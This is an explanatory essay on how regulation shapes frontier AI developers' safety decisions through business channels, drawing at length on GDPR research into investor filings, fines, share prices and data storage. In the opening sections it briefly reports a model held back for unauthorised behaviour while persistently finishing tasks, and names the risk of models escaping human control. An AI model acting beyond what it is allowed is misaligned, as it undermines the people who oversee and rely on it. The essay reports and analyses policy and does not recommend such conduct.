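# How regulation changes frontier AI developers' safety decisions through business channels

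## How a legal rule becomes a business reason to act

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. Governments have begun to regulate these companies because their models might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or might escape human control. The size of these risks depends partly on whether developers are, in the words of Anthropic's chief executive, "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

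The word "required" obscures how a law usually affects what managers decide to do with a new model. The law mostly works indirectly, by giving one of the options an advantage or disadvantage that managers weigh with other considerations. It seldom puts an official in the room where they decide. Business channels are the routes by which a rule creates such an advantage or disadvantage.

### Five ways into one decision

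In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar." Her stated reasons were about the model, not any law, but a law could easily enter a decision like this one, such as when a developer has a finished model and waiting customers but its testing team asks for six more weeks.

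Suppose a statute bars the developer from releasing anything until it finishes the tests it has publicly promised. Skipping the six weeks of tests would now open the sanction channel, which consists of fines, damages and binding orders for breaking a rule. Such sanctions were weak in European data protection law for a long time. In Lithuania, for example, the maximum administrative fine was 290 euros (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*).

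The reputation channel is the loss of trust among customers, staff, investors or politicians after a breach, an investigation or an incident. A company can lose trust without any law, but the law adds an official finding, which is harder to dismiss than one user's complaint. France's data protection authority once made Google announce on its search page that it had violated French law, and Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks such shaming may punish a consumer-facing firm more than a fine does. It has much less effect on a firm the public never deals with.

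For AI developers, recruits may matter as much as customers. Amodei claims that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that after a few of them gave that reason to the companies they turned down, those companies took an interest in the practice too. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but suspects that some candidates name the practice to look like a good fit, which would give rivals a false idea of how much recruits care.

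A company loses money through the two channels above if it breaks a rule, and through the practice channel if it obeys, because it has to change its products, data use or internal procedures. Here, obeying means paying for testers' time and computing power and losing six weeks of sales. But the practice channel can also make delay easier, because once a law has forced a developer to hire a testing team and build the equipment, another round of tests costs it less than it would a company starting from nothing.

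Regulation can also reach a developer through the partner channel, in which a company and its vendors, contractors, business customers or insurers pass duties and costs to one another. A downstream company, such as one that sells hospital software built on the developer's model, may have legal duties it can't meet without seeing the developer's test results, so it requires those results in the contract. An insurer might make them a condition of cover. The developer's largest customer may then refuse an untested model even if no regulator has looked at it.

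The last reason is market access. An authority may threaten to block or restrict the product in a jurisdiction, or to force its withdrawal. The developer must then compare six weeks of lost sales with losing all sales in a country for as long as the block lasts. That is a strong reason to wait, but only in that country. The developer could still release the model everywhere else on schedule, and if the danger crosses borders, the law would delay the launch there without reducing the risk very much.

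Four of these channels match headings that *Privacy Legislation as Business Risks* (Wong, Chong and Aspegren, 2023) drew from technology companies' reports to investors. The paper's fifth heading is cybersecurity. Market access has no heading of its own, but the paper quotes a Salesforce report that mentions trouble offering services in certain locations.

### What counts as a safety decision

A safety decision is a choice that alters the risk a model poses, such as whether to train, test, restrict, delay, release or withdraw it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that risk assessments should determine "whether and how" a developer deploys a model, with outcomes from unrestricted release to no release. They doubted that companies would do this reliably on their own, and suggested that governments might need to punish non-compliance or license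 deployment.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding which safeguards a model needs. Writing such a document is not itself a safety decision, and it may lead to many safety decisions or to none. A fair test for a framework or a press statement is whether the model, its safeguards or the set of people with access would have been different without it.

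Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 closely mixed safety decisions with policy proposals. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both are safety decisions. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones, which becomes a safety decision when the company actually holds a model back for that period. In the same essay, Amodei set out the legislation he thinks Congress should pass. His proposals may eventually matter a great deal, but they did not affect any model that day.

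### When breaking the rule pays

Economists have a simple account of when a penalty deters. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, his Nobel lecture, traced it to an afternoon when he was late for a student's oral examination. He could pay for a car park or leave the car illegally on the street. He weighed the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the penalty against the price of the car park, and parked on the street. (He did not get a ticket.)

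Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the rule as a first approximation: what deters an offender is the probability of punishment times the punishment. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction weighs $100. This product is the expected penalty. For a company that cares only about profit, the full rule is that it complies when

C < p × F + L

where C is the cost of complying, p the probability that the authorities catch and penalise a breach, F the penalty, and L whatever else the company expects to lose by breaking the rule.

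An invented example shows how much can depend on L. Suppose the six-week delay would cost the developer $40 million in profit, the fine for releasing early is $10 million, and the developer puts the chance of getting caught at 20%. The expected penalty is $2 million, so it releases early. Better policing wouldn't change that decision, because even a certain fine of $10 million is cheaper than waiting.

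If the breach is discovered, the developer will also lose business clients worth $250 million in future profit. A 20% chance of that is an expected loss of $50 million. The expected fine brings the total to $52 million, so the developer waits. Any threatened loss of future profit above $190 million would have been enough to make it wait.

The threat of losing customers still depends on detection, because customers leave only if they find out about the breach. If the chance of discovery drops to 10%, the expected loss falls to $26 million, and the developer releases after all. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the Texas Law Review, predicts more resistance to legal rules where breaches are hard to detect and compliance is especially costly. Inside a private company, a skipped safety test could well be hard to detect, and the test itself could well be especially costly to run.

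Regulators also have limited budgets, so the probability of a penalty, p, is rarely as high as the public might like. Raising the size of the penalty, F, can compensate, but Stigler points out that if a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Similarly, a law that fined a developer equally for a late report and for a skipped bioweapons test would give it no reason to put the test first. Penalties therefore have to increase with the seriousness of the offence, but they can't exceed what the company is able to pay.

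Zuiderveen Borgesius sorts firms by whether they mean well and whether they know the law, and the calculation fits only the firm that knows the law and treats fines as a business expense. A well-meaning firm that doesn't know the law needs information more than threats. He calls the categories simplifications, and frontier developers seem to fit more than one. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission; thezvi replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Such mixed motives make a law's effect hard to measure, because a company that would have delayed its model anyway looks the same as one that delayed it because of the law.

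### Three grades of evidence

What companies tell investors is the weakest of the three grades. Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It includes risk factors, which describe what could harm the company. These deserve more trust than a press release because misleading investors in them is expensive. Wong and colleagues note that in 2019 the SEC imposed a $100 million penalty on Facebook for describing misuse of user data as hypothetical when the company knew it had happened.

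Still, a risk factor shows what managers (or their lawyers) thought worth mentioning, not what anyone did about it. In *Whose Risks Count*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cite a rise in the share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk, from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Some of that increase is probably boilerplate. They also note that cybersecurity risk disclosures had some connection with later breaches until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were much exposed to it.

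A deeper limit is that a company has to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would care about it, so harm to outsiders counts only when it could hurt the company financially. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2025), a study of 10-K filings, found that legal and competitive risks dominate what companies say about AI. Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved and checked whether each company had disclosed that type of risk. For half of the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after, the company disclosed it neither before the incident nor in the next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like public information or democratic processes. Even a vague sentence about the right type of risk counted as disclosure.

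Visible changes, such as a removed feature, a new age check, or a model that stays off the market, are better evidence. Anyone can confirm that a chatbot no longer works in a given country, but a postponed training run is harder to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's delay, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins.

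A visible change in a company's behaviour may have nothing to do with the law that preceded it. The company may have already planned the change, or a scandal, a lawsuit or a rival's move around the same time may have prompted it. Lawmakers also sometimes write into law what the better companies already do, in which case the practice led to the rule. A change made before a law takes effect may still be a response to it, because companies can see the law coming. Anthropic's delay followed a run of incidents in the industry. Amodei's essay about it came out eleven days after the company's stock market debut, but according to Tech Trenches, the company had already told investors in a filing of 26 October, before the listing, about a delay of more than a month. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern lay behind the decision and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety (Ortutay,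 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). These facts are consistent with several explanations for the delay.

The strongest grade of evidence is a study that compares companies under the law with similar companies outside it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to put their safety records in financial filings. Mines might have been getting safer anyway, so the useful comparison is with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC and so had nothing new to disclose. If injuries fell further at the mines under the rule, the rule becomes a much better explanation.

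Frontier AI is badly suited to such studies. There are only a handful of developers, the same laws tend to apply to all of them at once, and they sell much the same models everywhere, so there are hardly any unaffected developers to compare them with. Privacy law is easier to study this way because it covers vast numbers of websites and apps, many of which have close equivalents outside its territory.

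### The laws in question

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It covers any organisation that processes the personal data of people in the EU, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 2020, gives Californians similar but narrower privacy rights. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

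The privacy laws have been around longer. Europe has had data protection rules since a 1995 directive, and companies have had more than eight years under the GDPR in which to warn investors, change products and pay fines. Even so, Zuiderveen Borgesius, writing before the GDPR, conceded that "causal relationships are hard to prove" and relied on indirect signs. Many European websites were ignoring a 2009 rule that required consent for tracking cookies, but they had started to tell visitors about cookies, which was roughly what a 2002 rule had required. He also noted that companies were lobbying hard in Brussels over the law that became the GDPR, and doubted they would have done so if they thought they could ignore it.

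## Privacy law in the investor filings of nine technology companies

Heavy lobbying suggests that companies expect a law to hurt them, but it doesn't show which parts of their business they expect it to hurt. Companies have to be more specific with their investors. Wong and colleagues read the annual reports that nine technology companies filed between 2015 and 2020, the years in which the GDPR and the CCPA passed and took effect. They found the two laws in warnings about reputation, products, customers and security, as well as in warnings about regulation, the only place they had expected them.

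### What a risk factor is

A Form 10-K has fifteen standard items, and the risk factors are Item 1A. Management writes the report, in practice through its lawyers, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that it is accurate. In 1964, the SEC first advised sellers of speculative securities to list their main risks. It required the list for all share offerings in 1982 and in annual reports in 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes*.

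Lawyers draft risk factors carefully because they protect the company as well as warn investors. Investors can sue a company for misleading them, but US law generally protects a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. A generic warning, such as that demand may fall, probably doesn't qualify, according to *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Katten. In April 2026 a court dismissed a suit against the database company MongoDB partly because its filings had warned that customers might use its main product more slowly than expected. The statutory protection doesn't cover statements made for an initial public offering, such as those in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus.

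A company can also lose this protection when it describes a present problem as a future possibility, which is what Facebook's $100 million penalty was for. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, warned that it might have excess inventory. Its shareholders claimed that it already had too much and was selling it at a discount, and in 2025 an appeals court found the claim plausible enough to proceed. In February 2026 another court let a similar claim against the toy maker Funko go ahead, reasoning that a warning about what might happen implies that it hasn't happened yet. Such rulings are still fairly uncommon, and they don't establish that the company committed fraud.

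A company therefore has a much stronger reason to mention every serious risk and keep the descriptions up to date than to leave anything out.

### Five places where the laws appear

Wong and colleagues chose influential companies with different business models. The sample included six annual filings each from Microsoft, Salesforce, Facebook, Google, Apple and Amazon, two from Uber, and one each from Airbnb and DoorDash, which went public at the end of the period. The 40 filings contained 672 pages of risk factors.

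The researchers selected passages that mentioned privacy, personal data or a data protection law, and coded 365 of them. For each passage, they recorded the risk, the people involved, the circumstances and the harm to the company. Two researchers coded each filing independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. They started with each company's earliest filing and worked forward to see what changed as the laws arrived.

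The paper reports that all the companies discussed privacy risks before the two laws, although only six have filings that old. Once the laws were in effect, every company except Apple and Amazon named at least one in its filings. Apple and Amazon also handled Europeans' and Californians' data, so the absence of a law's name from a company's filings is poor evidence that the law doesn't matter to the company.

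Fines and lawsuits were the most obvious worry. Most companies added the new laws to their existing warnings about legal penalties, and in 2019 Facebook and Google each devoted a separate passage to privacy law. Uber told investors about both regulators' penalties and a part of the CCPA that lets consumers sue for $100 to $750 each after certain data breaches. If a breach exposed the data of ten million Californians and all of them won the minimum, the company would owe $1 billion. Wong and colleagues note that such damages could in theory exceed the GDPR's fines. Private lawsuits are part of the sanction channel, but they don't depend on a regulator's budget, so they can raise the probability that a company pays as well as the amount.

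Google warned in 2018 that violating the GDPR could bring "reputational harm" along with penalties and disruption to its business, a clear example of the reputation channel. DoorDash, the food delivery company, worried that a privacy incident at a competitor could damage the public's view of the whole industry. If DoorDash was right, some of the reputational damage from one company's carelessness falls on its competitors, including the careful ones.

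Facebook gave the best example of the practice channel. It relied on data about what people do on other companies' websites and apps to choose advertisements and check whether they worked. In its 2020 filing, it wrote that laws including the GDPR and the CCPA had affected its use of this data, and that the limits on targeting had "negatively impacted our advertising revenue." Advertising made up 97% of its revenue in the last quarter of that year.

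Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR worked, at least in advertising, but they may be giving it too much credit. Facebook also complained that Apple and Google were planning to limit the same signals through their operating systems and browsers, and the passages the paper quotes don't separate the cost of the law from the cost of those changes.

Salesforce sells software to other businesses, so its filings discussed its customers' legal duties as well as its own. It warned that it might have to change its services so that "Salesforce or our customers" could meet the new requirements. As early as 2015, it had mentioned the cost of educating buyers about privacy law during the sales process. Here the partner channel turns a customer's legal duty into a product requirement for the supplier. The paper groups these warnings under "external stakeholders", a category broader than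 the partner channel because it also includes ordinary users who opt out of tracking.

The fifth heading, cybersecurity, is more a subject than a channel, because a single attack can lead to a fine, bad publicity and expensive new procedures, which are three channels. In 2018, for example, Facebook told investors that Ireland's data protection authority was investigating it after a cyber-attack that September. The SEC's 2011 guidance gave companies another reason to write about cybersecurity.

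The companies' warnings about moving data abroad involve market access. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let companies send personal data from the EU to the United States. Airbnb, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce all warned of possible problems with such transfers. Wong and colleagues treat this as a matter of internal practice, which is reasonable for a company that can keep the data in Europe or find another legal basis for moving it. A company that can do neither may have to stop offering the service there.

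### Larger counts

A sample of nine companies can show that a type of warning exists, but not how common it is. *Corporations Cite Reputational Damage As Biggest Cyber Risk* (Sheridan, 2016) reports an earlier search by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which covered the 10-K filings of more than 100 listed companies. Among the companies that disclosed a privacy risk, 83% cited harm to their reputation, 60% civil litigation, 51% regulatory enforcement and 43% failure to comply with privacy law.

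Sheridan's article presents reputation as the risk that companies worry about most, but the percentages add up to far more than 100. They must therefore show how many companies mentioned each harm, rather than how many ranked it first. A company could mention its reputation in passing and worry more about a fine.

The original ranking may partly reflect how weak the sanctions were in December 2016, when the GDPR's fines were still more than a year away. In the third of these annual studies, IAPP found that concern about legal action over privacy violations had risen by nearly 20 percent in a year.

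The 2016 count also found that only 47% of companies mentioned the mishandling of data by business partners and vendors. Rita Heimes, IAPP's research director, thought the danger justified a higher figure. If she was right, the filings understated the importance of the partner channel.

Testing whether the GDPR itself changed what companies wrote requires a comparison group. In *Does the Market Value Attention to Data Privacy?*, Boroomand, Leiponen and Vasudeva sampled 1,259 US-listed companies in information, finance, retail and healthcare. They extracted about 129,000 sentences containing the word "data" from 8,707 of the companies' annual reports, filed between 2010 and 2019. They then used a statistical model to sort the sentences into seven topics based on which words tended to occur together. One topic was privacy, and they measured a company's attention to privacy by how much of that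 topic appeared in its report.

One study compared companies that had sales in the EU with similar companies that had none, before and after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. The companies with EU sales added about 1.4 more sentences on privacy to their investor filings than the others did. A simpler count of privacy words gave a similar result. The effect is small, but it's hard to attribute to a general trend of writing more about data, because most other data topics showed no such change.

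Companies without European sales also wrote more about privacy if more of their competitors sold in Europe. The GDPR thus seems to have influenced companies it didn't cover, including those in the comparison group, so the figure of 1.4 sentences may be an underestimate.

This comparison still measures text, which Boroomand and colleagues treat as a sign of managers' attention. They argue that a company is unlikely to act on something its managers haven't noticed, but they accept that noticing doesn't guarantee action.

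### Respecting privacy is a risk too

The nine companies treated violating someone's privacy as the risk when they wrote about fines, reputation and data breaches, but when they wrote about their products and users, the risk was often that people might get more privacy. Facebook, for example, told investors that a growing number of Europeans were opting out of some kinds of ad targeting. It described this as a threat to revenue, although it is roughly what the GDPR was intended to achieve.

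Wong and colleagues call the two attitudes "somewhat contradictory," but a manager deciding whether to comply has to consider both. A privacy law can make both obeying it and breaking it more expensive, and a strict law with weak enforcement may give a profit-minded company more reason to cheat than a mild law would.

Sometimes the conflict is between two groups the company wants to protect. Airbnb screens hosts with measures such as background checks, partly to protect guests from things like hidden cameras. It warned that new privacy rules could make this screening harder. DoorDash worried that lax checks on its drivers could lead to lawsuits, but that drivers could find more thorough checks invasive. In these cases a company can't simply choose the option with more privacy, because each option gives more privacy or safety to a different group.

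According to *Customer data privacy & security as a firm strategy* (2026), investment in privacy reduces a company's revenue or valuation but also its risk of litigation. Boroomand and colleagues likewise found that more attention to privacy was associated with a lower market value. They estimated that each extra sentence about privacy lowered a company's Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to the book value of its assets, by 4.9. The direction is plausible but the size isn't, because a single sentence would take a company from five times the book value of its assets to almost nothing.

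They also used the GDPR to estimate how managers' attention to privacy affects a company's value. This works only if the law lowered that value entirely through its effect on attention. The GDPR could have lowered it directly, through compliance costs and lost data, regardless of how many sentences the company wrote about privacy.

Moffett, Chisam and colleagues (2026) found evidence in the other direction in *Data Privacy Is a Growth Strategy*. They looked at 360 company announcements of new or better privacy practices over 14 years, and found that markets consistently rewarded the companies, especially those that had suffered a data breach before. The findings may differ because companies choose what to announce, and presumably announce what they expect investors to like, whereas a legal duty applies to their competitors too. Boroomand and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their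 own result: better privacy practices didn't help companies stand out. An AI developer that sells itself on safety might face the same problem if a law made its rivals equally careful, although it would also no longer lose business to less careful ones.

Wong and colleagues suggest that employees who want more privacy should present it to managers as a way to avoid regulatory and reputational risk, because an appeal to what is good for users may not persuade them. A safety team could argue for another round of tests in the same way. But the sales team can also argue from business risk, and its estimate of lost revenue will probably be more precise.

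### What the filings can't show

Wong and colleagues don't claim that their nine companies represent the industry. They also say that, as outsiders, they can't fully determine from the filings why a company described a risk in a particular way. They disclose in their acknowledgements that Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave money to the Berkeley centre that supported the work, though the researchers kept full control of it. The funding matters because many of the paper's best examples come from Facebook, but anyone can check the quotations against the public filings.

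Boilerplate is a more serious problem. The 672 pages come to about 17 pages of risk factors per filing. In Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled that when the agency extended the risk-factor requirement to annual reports in 2005, its commissioners expected two or three pages on what "keeps management up at night." Since 2020 the SEC has required a summary if the section is longer than 15 pages, and many companies have kept the long list and added a summary.

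IAPP's *How do the largest U.S. companies evaluate privacy risk?* found that all of the 150 largest listed US companies named cyber-attacks as a current risk in their 2016 filings, up from 86% the year before. Repeating this count in the next study could reveal little, because it had already reached 100%.

Atkins has suggested protecting companies from some of the liability that makes them list generic risks. The idea was still a concept in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). If the SEC adopts it, the remaining warnings might be better evidence of what worries each company. But they would be harder to compare with older filings, since a company might drop a warning only because it no longer had to give it.

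Wong and colleagues respond well to the complaint about boilerplate by pointing out that risk factors also contain statements of fact. Besides warning that the GDPR might affect it, Facebook reported that it had changed how it asked for consent in Europe, that more users were opting out, and that it had limited its use of signals for some Californians. Companies also disclosed investigations and breaches that had already happened. These statements deserve more weight than predictions because a company is liable for getting them wrong and can't excuse them as forecasts.

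In early 2026 the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to introduce their risk factors with a disclaimer, which Ervine (2026) quotes in *A Disclaimer for Your Risk Factors*. Under the suggested wording, the section is opinion about the future, any past events in it are only examples, and the company isn't saying whether a given risk has already come true. A company would still find it hard to disown a definite statement, such as Facebook's about its lost revenue. But if a company used this disclaimer, a researcher couldn't treat its silence about past breaches as a sign that there weren't any. The filings that Wong and colleagues read are older than this advice, so the factual statements in them may be more useful than those in future filings.

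A company can truthfully report a change without revealing its size. A new consent screen could halve the data that a company collects or make almost no difference, depending on its design and what people click. Boroomand and colleagues tried to connect the text of filings with an outcome outside them, and found that companies had fewer data breaches when the GDPR and breaches at competitors led them to focus more on privacy. They offer this as evidence against the view that 10-K filings are legal documents with no connection to what companies do. But the GDPR also required companies to secure their data, so engineers could have reduced breaches while lawyers separately added the sentences about privacy.

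*Privacy policies and consumer data extraction*, a study of US firms, found that firms that extracted a lot of consumer data were more likely to report privacy risks to investors and also had more cybersecurity incidents. The warnings therefore have some connection with how exposed a company is. As regulation tightened, firms also made their privacy policies longer, more transparent and easier to find, but they didn't necessarily rely less on collecting data. To see whether collection falls after a law takes effect, researchers have to measure it directly, as several did on websites and in apps after the GDPR.

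## What companies changed after the GDPR

Outside researchers can't inspect companies' databases, so they have studied the GDPR's effects through share prices, a cloud-computing provider's records of how much data its customers store, and old privacy policies saved by the Internet Archive. These sources mostly show what the law cost companies and how they responded. Far fewer researchers have studied whether anyone's privacy improved.

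France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), warns against generalising from this research. Most of it concerns the digital economy, particularly advertising technology, where the GDPR has especially strong effects because businesses depend on personal data.

### The fines so far

European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in known GDPR fines by 10 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). They imposed about €1.2 billion of that in the latest year, roughly the same as the year before. The true total could be higher or lower, because some authorities keep fines confidential and some companies have won appeals. The French figures also include some fines under other privacy rules.

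A few very large fines make up most of the total imposed under the GDPR. Ireland, where Meta and TikTok have their EU headquarters, has imposed €4.04 billion in fines, including eight of the ten largest. Nine of the ten largest were against big technology companies. The largest is still the €1.2 billion fine Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

Ordinary companies face much smaller fines. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues) examined 25 fines from 2019 against listed companies or their subsidiaries. The average fine was about 0.15% of the parent company's revenue, far below the 4% maximum. The ten fines from Spain totaled only €388,000.

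Some of the larger penalties also shrank when companies contested them. The penalty for British Airways' owner fell from £190 million to £20 million, and Marriott's fell from £99.2 million to £18.4 million. A manager estimating the expected penalty should therefore use what companies end up paying, which may be a small fraction of the sum first reported.

### Why a share price can fall by more than the fine

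A fine may also lower a company's share price, which matters to managers who own shares. To measure this loss, researchers have to estimate what the price would have done without the fine. They look at how the share usually moves with the wider market and use this to predict its return:

predicted return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. Suppose a share has no drift and a β of 1.2. If the market rises by 1%, the share's predicted return is 1.2%. If the share actually falls by 0.3%, its abnormal return is −1.5%.

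Ford and colleagues predicted each share's returns from its usual behaviour over 120 trading days, then added up the differences between its actual and predicted returns after the fine. From the day of the announcement to the third trading day after it, the shares returned about 1% less than predicted on average, and 19 of the 25 results were negative. But by the tenth day the average difference was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

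A 1% fall in share price can be larger than a fine. A company worth €10 billion would lose €100 million in value, even if the fine was only €5 million. Investors may have good reason to react this strongly, because an official finding can lead to compensation claims or force the company to give up a profitable use of data. The share price reflects all the losses investors expect, including lost customers.

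The average loss in market value was €1.2 billion, about 70 times the average fine of nearly €17 million. Ford and colleagues also report that the loss averaged nearly 29,000 times the fine, but that number is misleading because it is an average of ratios, so a few tiny fines dominate it. BNP Paribas, for example, lost almost €1 billion in value after a €2,000 fine, and other news or chance is a more likely cause than the fine.

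Even the €1.2 billion is doubtful. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total, and the calculation applies market values from February 2021 to fines from 2019. The calculation also counts gains as losses. The shares of the property company Deutsche Wohnen did 3.2% better than predicted after a €14.5 million fine, but the average includes the resulting €437 million gain as a loss.

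The 1% dip is more believable, although the researchers tried ten periods and based their further analysis on the one with the largest fall. A chief executive who plans to hold shares for years has little reason to fear a dip that disappears within two weeks.

Investors also seem to have reacted to the law itself. *Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) compared US companies exposed to the GDPR with others that weren't. In the week the law became enforceable, the exposed companies lost 0.7% to 1.1% of their market value relative to the rest. A press release from the University of East Anglia puts the total loss at between $42 billion and $76 billion. The study attributes part of this loss to slower sales growth.

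The GDPR took effect for every exposed company in the same week, so its effect can't be separated from that of any other bad news that week for companies with European business. Investors had also known the date for two years, so the fall presumably reflects only what still surprised them.

The same research suggests that breaches became more expensive for companies. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* reports that the share prices of companies under the law fell by up to 5.3% in the five days around a breach announcement, compared with companies not under it. This drop gives companies a stronger reason to invest in security than a brief dip after a fine, but also a reason to keep breaches quiet.

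### Facebook's fine and the order that came with it

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a $5 billion settlement with Facebook. The agency claimed the company had violated a 2012 order against misleading users about their privacy. The settlement was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, more than double the GDPR's 4% limit on fines. It also equaled about 60% of all the GDPR fines that DLA Piper had counted by January 2026.

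Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% on the day newspapers reported that the FTC had approved its $5 billion settlement. The company had told investors in April to expect a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, so they had already taken most of it into account, and the settlement left its advertising business largely unchanged. Share prices respond to how news differs from what investors expected, so an event study of that day would suggest that the fine made Facebook more valuable. The rise doesn't prove that the fine was harmless, but it does show that investors can welcome news of a huge fine when they expected worse.

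The 20-year order that came with the fine dealt more directly with everyday decisions than the fine did. It required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document the result. It also created an independent privacy committee on the board and required an outside assessor to check the company's privacy programme every two years. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance personally and could face penalties for a false certification.

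A fine affects the next product only if managers fear another fine, but a mandatory review applies to every launch. A mandatory safety test would similarly apply to each new AI model. The review also creates records that a regulator can use later. But a company can document its decisions carefully and still collect as much data as before. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it did too little to restrict data collection.

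In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order, citing gaps the assessor had found. The agency proposed to stop Meta from profiting from the data of people under 18, and to block new products until the assessor confirmed the privacy programme complied. Meta disputed the accusations and went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order.

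The reviews may well have changed some products, but no one can observe what Facebook would have released without the order. The GDPR had also taken effect a year before the settlement, which makes it even harder to attribute a particular change to the FTC.

### Storing less data

The working paper *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) provides better evidence on the practice channel. It uses a large cloud-computing provider's monthly records of how much data tens of thousands of companies stored and how much computing they did from 2015 to 2021. It compares companies that operated only in the EU with similar companies in the same industries that operated only in the United States.

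Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation relative to the American ones. Their storage may still have grown, but more slowly than the American companies' did. For example, if a German and an American manufacturer both stored 100 units before the law, and the German company later stored 120 while the American one stored 160, the German company's storage would have grown but would be 25% below the American company's.

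The researchers checked whether companies had moved data to another cloud provider or to their own machines, but found similar results for companies that used only one provider and for start-ups, which tend not to have their own machines. The results also held when they excluded companies that used the cloud for websites, so cookie banners can't fully explain the decline. The decline appeared in manufacturing and services as well as software, which partly addresses CNIL's concern that most studies are about advertising.

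Demirer and colleagues then estimated what this change in behaviour implied about costs. Companies acted as if the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive, a figure that includes security, record-keeping and the risk of penalties. The increase was smaller for larger companies. But data is a small part of what most companies spend money on, so total production costs rose by much less:

| Industry | Increase in the cost of data | Increase in total production costs |
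|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The estimates of total costs are less certain than the storage figures. They depend on a model of how companies combine data with computation, and on a rough calculation of how much both matter to the rest of the business.

The extra cost across the industries studied is €18.1 billion a year, about fifteen times the GDPR fines of the latest year. Companies thus seem to spend far more on compliance than on fines. This may be rational, because regulators would impose more fines if more companies ignored the law. But the gap suggests that many companies comply for reasons other than the average fine, such as fear of a very large one, pressure from customers, or a wish to follow the law.

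The study excludes multinationals, including the technology giants that receive the largest fines. It also measures only production costs, so it would not capture a product that a company never developed because of the law. Demirer and colleagues note that other researchers, including Frey and Presidente, have looked at profits and sales instead. Those figures can reflect lost revenue as well as higher costs, but many things besides privacy law affect them.

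For most of these companies, storing less data was fairly cheap and didn't stop them from selling their main product. A law that delays a new AI model holds back the developer's main product, so AI developers may not comply as willingly.

### Duties passed to suppliers

The GDPR made the partner channel part of the law by requiring a company that hands personal data to a supplier to vet that supplier and limit by contract what it does with the data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes how this extended the law's reach well beyond the companies that deal with the public. Large multinationals demanded commitments on security, breach notification and how long data is kept, and a great many suppliers had to agree. To the suppliers, the pressure appeared to come from business partners rather than a government.

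But signing a contract is much easier than checking what happens on someone else's servers. If nobody checks, the contract mainly determines who pays after something goes wrong.

The duty to vet suppliers may also favour the biggest ones. A website might use dozens of outside services to sell advertisements or count visitors. If it has to check each of them, it has a reason to drop some and will probably keep the well-known ones. The research that Demirer and colleagues review is consistent with this. Several studies found that websites used fewer tracking tools after the GDPR, and Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg were among those who found that the advertising technology market became more concentrated.

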